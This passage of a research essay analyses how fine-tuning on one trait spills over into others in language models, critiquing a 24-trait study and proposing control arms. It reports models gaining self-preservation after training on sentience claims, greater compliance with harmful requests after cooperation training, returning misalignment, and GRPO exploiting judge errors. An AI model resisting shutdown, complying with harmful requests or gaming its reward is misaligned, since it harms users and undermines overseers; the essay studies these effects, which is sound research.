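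A second assumption is that the developer has measured the whole mediator. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that misalignment returned in their longer runs through features or layers they hadn't blocked. Nadaf edited a persona subspace out of a trained model's weights, but when he extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear. If the developer misses part of the mediator, its contribution counts as a direct effect, which makes shared representations look less important than they are. The same happens if training changes the direction that represents flattery and the developer keeps using the old one. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the layer they measured and those below it.

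Mediation analysis also gives a single answer only if the routes don't interact. The developer could instead calculate the indirect effect in the random arm, as Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), by raising the shared feature there to its level in the unmatched arm. If this increases flattery by 5 points rather than 8, the feature has more influence in a model that has learned from flattering text. She should report both numbers, since both are valid.

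### Random directions and equal learning

Every intervention needs a control that applies the same operation to random directions. If the developer adds a vector, the random vector should have the same length. If she removes a subspace, the random subspace should have the same number of dimensions and account for as much of the model's activity. Nadaf's random subspace matched the persona subspace in dimensions but not in activity, so removing it may have disturbed the model less for that reason alone. Several random draws are better than one because a single draw could overlap with something important by chance.

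Runs with and without the intervention must also reach the same gain in confidence. In Kaczér and colleagues' legal-advice results, steering reduced misalignment on general questions by 96% but also reduced bad legal advice by 83%. Some of the protection may therefore come from weaker learning, as it would in the crossed experiment if a block halved all learning.

Training the steered model for longer can make the gains equal, but it can also weaken the intervention. Misalignment returned in the runs by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, and Wichers and colleagues report preliminary signs that inoculation protects less well over more training steps. The developer should therefore choose a gain in confidence that every arm reaches early, and keep measuring flattery afterward to see whether the effect lasts.

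## What a 24-trait spillover study can attribute to each route

Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time and measured all 24 after every run, which gives a grid of spillover between pairs of traits. They didn't match their training answers for off-target traits or block any direction inside their models. Most of the patterns in the grid that seem to support selection or shared representations are consistent with both.

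### Raising and scoring the traits

The traits include sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking, cooperation, care for animals and claims to be sentient. The researchers raised each trait with a system prompt, with eight example exchanges placed before the question, with SFT on 50 answers that showed the trait, and with GRPO. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before it is trained to be an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. The researchers did 240 runs to raise traits, one for each combination of trait, method and model they tested, plus some SFT runs that lowered a trait.

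The score of trait B for a model X is

score_B(X) = (1/σ_B) · average over test prompts p of logit[(s_B(X, p) + 0.5) / 101]

where s_B is the judge's score from 0 to 100 and logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). The spillover S(A → B) is this score after raising A minus the score of the original model. The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Before the division by σ_B, a rise from 0 to 5 on the judge's scale counts as 2.45, while a rise from 50 to 55 counts as 0.20. A large S can therefore mean that a behaviour went from almost absent to rare.

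The scaling factor σ_B is the standard deviation of the logits across the original model and all versions produced by the same method. A spillover of 0.5 under SFT may therefore represent a different change in the judge's scores than a spillover of 0.5 under GRPO.

The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait rose by less than 0.2. SFT failed to raise agreeableness or care for the user in either instruction-tuned model. GRPO raised both traits but failed to raise utilitarian ethics in any model. The SFT and GRPO results are therefore missing different combinations of trait and model.

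In the remaining runs, the average off-target change was about a quarter of the change in the target trait (median ratio 0.27), and it tended to be larger when the target trait changed more. This ratio probably overstates spillover from the target because it averages absolute values, so chance changes add up instead of cancelling. It also includes drift and pairs of closely related traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation.

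The ratio was similar for every method, including system prompts and examples, which leave the weights unchanged. Prompting for one trait can therefore bring out others that the model already links to it. Hahm and colleagues saw the same in their models trained on documents about fictitious characters. When a system prompt specified only the rubber-duck style, such a model discouraged friendships in 45% of replies, compared with none for a model not trained on those documents.

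In the 24-trait grid, spillover from system prompts predicted spillover from SFT with a rank correlation of 0.58. The SFT answers themselves could also produce this correlation, because most of them came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If traits A and B are linked in Claude too, its answers for A will tend to show B. The correlation would favour shared representations if the answers contained no such links.

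### What the screening removed

The researchers tried to keep unintended traits out of their data. They scored every reference answer on all the other traits, removed questions whose answers differed too much on unintended traits, had a model rewrite the removed questions, and generated new ones to fill the gaps. Spillover after this screening is evidence that measured B content wasn't the whole cause, but the evidence is limited for four reasons.

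The filter removed a question only if the gap exceeded a threshold on more than one unintended trait. An answer that claims sentience and pleads not to be shut down could pass if self-preservation was the only unintended trait it showed. Gaps below the threshold could also remain in all 50 answers and be in the same direction.

The gap appears to be the difference between a high and a low answer to the same question, so it doesn't measure how either one differs from the student's own answers. If Claude's high and low answers both score 70 for warmth and the student's own score 50, the gap is zero, but training on the high answers would still make the student warmer.

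The screening for other traits covered the written answers used in SFT and as examples. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers during training, and nobody screened those.

### Which forecasts worked

The researchers compared several ways of forecasting SFT spillover. The table gives each forecast's rank correlation with the measured spillover across all pairs of different traits.

| Forecast based on | Correlation with SFT spillover |
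|---|---|
| SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| Drift in the same model | 0.58 |
| A system prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The same pair of traits in reverse | 0.18 |

The strong agreement between models is consistent with both routes. All three models trained on the same answers, so any flattery or self-preservation in the text reached all of them. Before fine-tuning, they had also learned from broadly similar text, and they may represent traits in similar ways.

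GRPO spillover agreed between models almost as well (0.63), although each model wrote its own answers. Spillover can therefore agree between models that don't share a fixed set of answers. But the models answered the same prompts for the same judge, and the answers each model wrote may have had similar correlations between traits. If so, selection would have shifted the models in similar ways.

Part of the agreement may also be unrelated to which trait was trained. If every fine-tune makes all three models less caring, their grids will match on care for the user whichever trait the researchers raised. Subtracting this drift from each model's grid before comparing them would show how much agreement remains. A factor analysis gives some indication. The researchers first subtracted each method's average spillover, and three groups of traits still appeared in all three models. One group combined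 sycophancy with narcissism, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. This is good evidence that spillover has a common structure beyond drift, but traits could move together because they share a representation or because they occur in the same answers.

The order of the forecasts doesn't show which cause is larger either. Drift is an average over many runs, whereas the GRPO forecast for each pair of traits comes from one run with one random seed, so noise will lower the GRPO forecast's correlation more.

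Claude's forecasts come closest to a direct comparison of explanations. In separate conditions, the researchers told Claude to assume that SFT teaches surface style, that traits are directions in activation space, or that training shifts the assistant's persona, among other theories. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly improved on Claude's own judgement. Claude could read the questions, system prompts and scoring rubrics, but its forecasts don't test how well the B content of the training answers predicts spillover.

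### Cooperation and claimed sentience

Training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84 on average) and more punitive (+0.62). It also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Forecasts from human psychology were wrong about the direction of all four changes. SFT on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest rise in a harmful trait after training for a benign trait.

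Neither result shows which route caused the spillover. Cooperative answers may go along with whatever someone proposes, in which case the training text already contains general compliance, though not with harmful requests. Or cooperation and harmful compliance may depend on a shared feature for doing what others want. Answers that claim sentience may mention a wish to continue existing, or the model may have learned from earlier text that sentient characters resist being switched off.

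Drift also accounts for some of the change. In Qwen3.5-9B, training for other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. We can't subtract this from the +0.84 cooperation result, which averages three models, but a sizeable part of that result may have little to do with cooperation.

### SFT on Claude's answers and GRPO on the model's own

The correlation between SFT and GRPO spillover is only 0.42. This could be because the two methods select differently, but it could also be because SFT used answers written by Claude, while GRPO reinforced the student's own.

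The amount of training differed too. In the Qwen models, SFT made about seven updates on a total of 50 answers. GRPO made up to fifteen updates, each on 80 new answers, and also made low-scoring answers less likely. GRPO's reward came from the judge that later scored all the traits, so it could exploit the judge's mistakes more directly than SFT could.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated two of these differences by comparing methods that do or don't train on the model's own samples, and that do or don't lower the probability of bad answers. They found that SFT damaged a model's earlier abilities more than GRPO did, even when both had learned a new task equally well from the same prompts. Training on the model's own samples kept it closer to its original behaviour, whether or not the method also lowered the probability of bad answers. When they used SFT on text from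 a model trained by reinforcement learning, the student learned and forgot roughly as much as it did under reinforcement learning.

Who wrote the training data may therefore explain much of the difference between the SFT and GRPO grids. This is an extrapolation, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy on standard tests, not dispositions. De la Fuente and Conmy's rewriting experiment is more direct evidence, since changing only the rewriter changed the strength of two traits. In another of their experiments, a student model kept most of its accuracy on difficult science questions when its own answers to unrelated questions were mixed into its training data, but not when a Claude model's answers to those unrelated questions were used instead.

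### Symmetry as a test

Spillover is symmetric if raising trait A changes trait B by as much as raising B changes A. The researchers tested this by predicting S(A → B) from S(B → A), and the correlation was 0.56 for GRPO but 0.18 for SFT. In the SFT runs, for example, training for humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered humility by only 0.08.

Symmetric spillover between two traits could come from a shared representation or from selection, because the gradient overlap between two answers and the covariance between two traits in a pool are each the same in both directions. If confident answers in the pool tend to flatter, selecting for either trait will raise the other.

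Both routes also give reasons to expect less symmetric spillover under SFT than under GRPO. The covariance argument assumes that the answers for both traits come from a common pool, but Claude wrote separate answers for each trait. For example, its answers claiming sentience may often mention self-preservation, while its answers about self-preservation rarely claim sentience. The overlap argument assumes that spillover in both directions depends on the same two answers. Under SFT, spillover from A to B depends on Claude's answer for A and the student's answer for B, while spillover from B to A depends on Claude's answer for B and the student's answer for A. Under GRPO, the student writes all the answers, although the questions still differ by trait.

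Drift also reduces symmetry. Suppose two traits have a symmetric link worth +0.3, and drift raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 1.0, whichever trait is trained. Training for the second trait then raises the first by 1.0, but training for the first lowers the second by 0.7. A judge that confuses two unrelated traits could instead make them look symmetrically linked, especially under GRPO, where the judge's scores are the reward.

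The two correlations also use slightly different forecasts. When the mirrored effect was negative, the researchers used a run that lowered the trait if they had one, but they had such runs only for SFT on seven traits.

### Drift and training on nothing in particular

The researchers measured drift in two ways. They averaged the spillover onto each trait from all the runs that targeted other traits. They also trained three copies of each model on datasets that resembled the others but had no target trait, which they call "nothing in particular". For Qwen3.5-9B, the two measures moved the following traits in the same direction by different amounts:

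| Trait | Average from other targets | Nothing in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across all traits and models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.46. Training Qwen3.5-9B without a target trait shifted its traits about half as much as typical spillover did, so attributing all off-target change to the target would greatly overstate the target's effect.

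The larger average from runs with other target traits may not be pure drift. The 24 traits include narcissism, spitefulness, power-seeking and punitiveness, and answers that show these traits probably show little care for the user. An average over such runs includes effects of selection and shared representations common to several targets. With a different list of traits, the same model might appear to drift differently. Training with no target trait avoids this problem, but it doesn't teach the model any definite trait, and learning one may itself cause some drift.

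Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base version. Its average changes across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the base version and the assistant. Some of that correlation is automatic because both quantities subtract the same starting scores, but a correlation of 0.72 remained after controlling for those scores. Changes from training on nothing in particular correlated at 0.43 with the same differences.

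Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the training that made the model an assistant. Earlier studies found a similar effect when researchers deliberately reversed a model's training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reported that models return quickly towards their pretraining behaviour when later fine-tuning opposes their post-training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models rebounded rapidly regardless of how long the first round of fine-tuning lasted. The 24-trait runs suggest that a weaker rebound can occur without deliberate reversal.

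This change would come through the model's parameters and wouldn't depend on the target. It could also come from the text, if the training answers were less caring than Qwen3.5-9B's usual ones. Training the model on a random sample of its own answers would separate these explanations, because such a sample adds no trait content on average. Any drift towards the base version would then have to come from the training process.

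### Swapping the guide model

Using an earlier version of their data, the researchers trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on untargeted answers from a different guide model. They then compared how each copy had changed with how its guide differed from the original Llama. The match was closest for the copy trained on answers from Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90), followed by the one trained on answers from GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). With Nemotron as the guide, the correlation was only 0.38, which could easily be chance. These figures may be somewhat inflated because both sides of each comparison subtract the same Llama scores.

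At least two of the guides therefore seem to have passed on their habits without anyone selecting answers for a trait. Nearly all the answers in the main SFT runs came from one guide, Claude. If Claude's answers are more cautious or less deferential than the student's, every SFT run will move the student that way, and the shift will appear as drift in the average over runs. The guide experiment had no target traits, so it can't show whether the spillover from trait A to trait B would change if a different model wrote the answers for A.

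### A shared axis in the activations

In another early experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each of 24 traits and measured how the average activations at layer 31 shifted on 50 neutral prompts. The component along a single shared axis was 52% of the length of a typical shift. Two such shifts with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of 0.52², or about 0.27. All 276 pairs had positive similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, including pairs of traits that are opposites in behaviour.

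The researchers describe the shared axis as drift. A likely explanation is that all 24 datasets taught the model to write like an assistant, or like the model that wrote the answers. The drift can't be a return to the base model, because the model they trained was a base model.

After the researchers removed the shared axis from their analysis, behaviourally opposite traits were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Of the six groups of traits they had found in behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations above chance. These results count against a simple version of the representation route, in which related traits lie along one direction and opposite traits point in opposite directions. They don't count against shared features that become active only in relevant conversations, since the prompts were neutral. The researchers also didn't block the axis in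 the model, so we don't know whether it affects behaviour.

### The arms that are missing

Hunter and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the contribution of the training data from that of the training process and the model. They reason that no dataset elicits just one trait, because an answer written in natural language nearly always gives subtle cues about many.

Without further training, the judge could score each set of 50 SFT answers, and the student's own answers to the same questions, on all 24 traits. If the differences between the two sets of scores predicted the spillover well after subtracting drift, content that the judge can recognise would be a strong candidate for the cause. If they predicted little of it, the cause would more likely be a shared representation or content that the judge misses.

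Separating the routes would take new runs. The following arms would have to be added for a target trait A and an off-target trait B:

| New training data | Compare with | Difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers by the student | Original model | Drift |
| Claude's untargeted answers to the same questions | Random answers by the student | The guide's habits |
| The student's answers selected for A | Random answers by the student | Both routes together |
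| The student's answers selected for A, with B matched to the pool | Random answers by the student | Shared representations, plus any B content the judge misses |
| Answers that GRPO rewarded, used for SFT | The GRPO run | The training method, with similar text |

When the student can't write good examples of A, *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) offers a possible substitute. Before ordinary SFT, it uses sampling to bring outside answers closer to what the student would write. That would reduce the effect of who wrote the examples, though the sampling might also change B.

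Another arm would keep the training answers fixed and change the model. Hahm and colleagues did this by first training Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in the 24-trait study, on their documents. The same method could link cooperation to an unrelated trait, and the 24-trait scoring could then measure how much spillover a known internal link produces.

Instead of repeating the whole grid, a researcher could start with three strong effects: cooperation on harmful compliance, claimed sentience on self-preservation, and certainty on agreeableness. All three targets can share the first two arms in the table, but each needs its own version of the other three arms and of the repeated GRPO runs, which makes 14 conditions. Nine runs of each would be 126 runs on one model, about half the original grid's 240.
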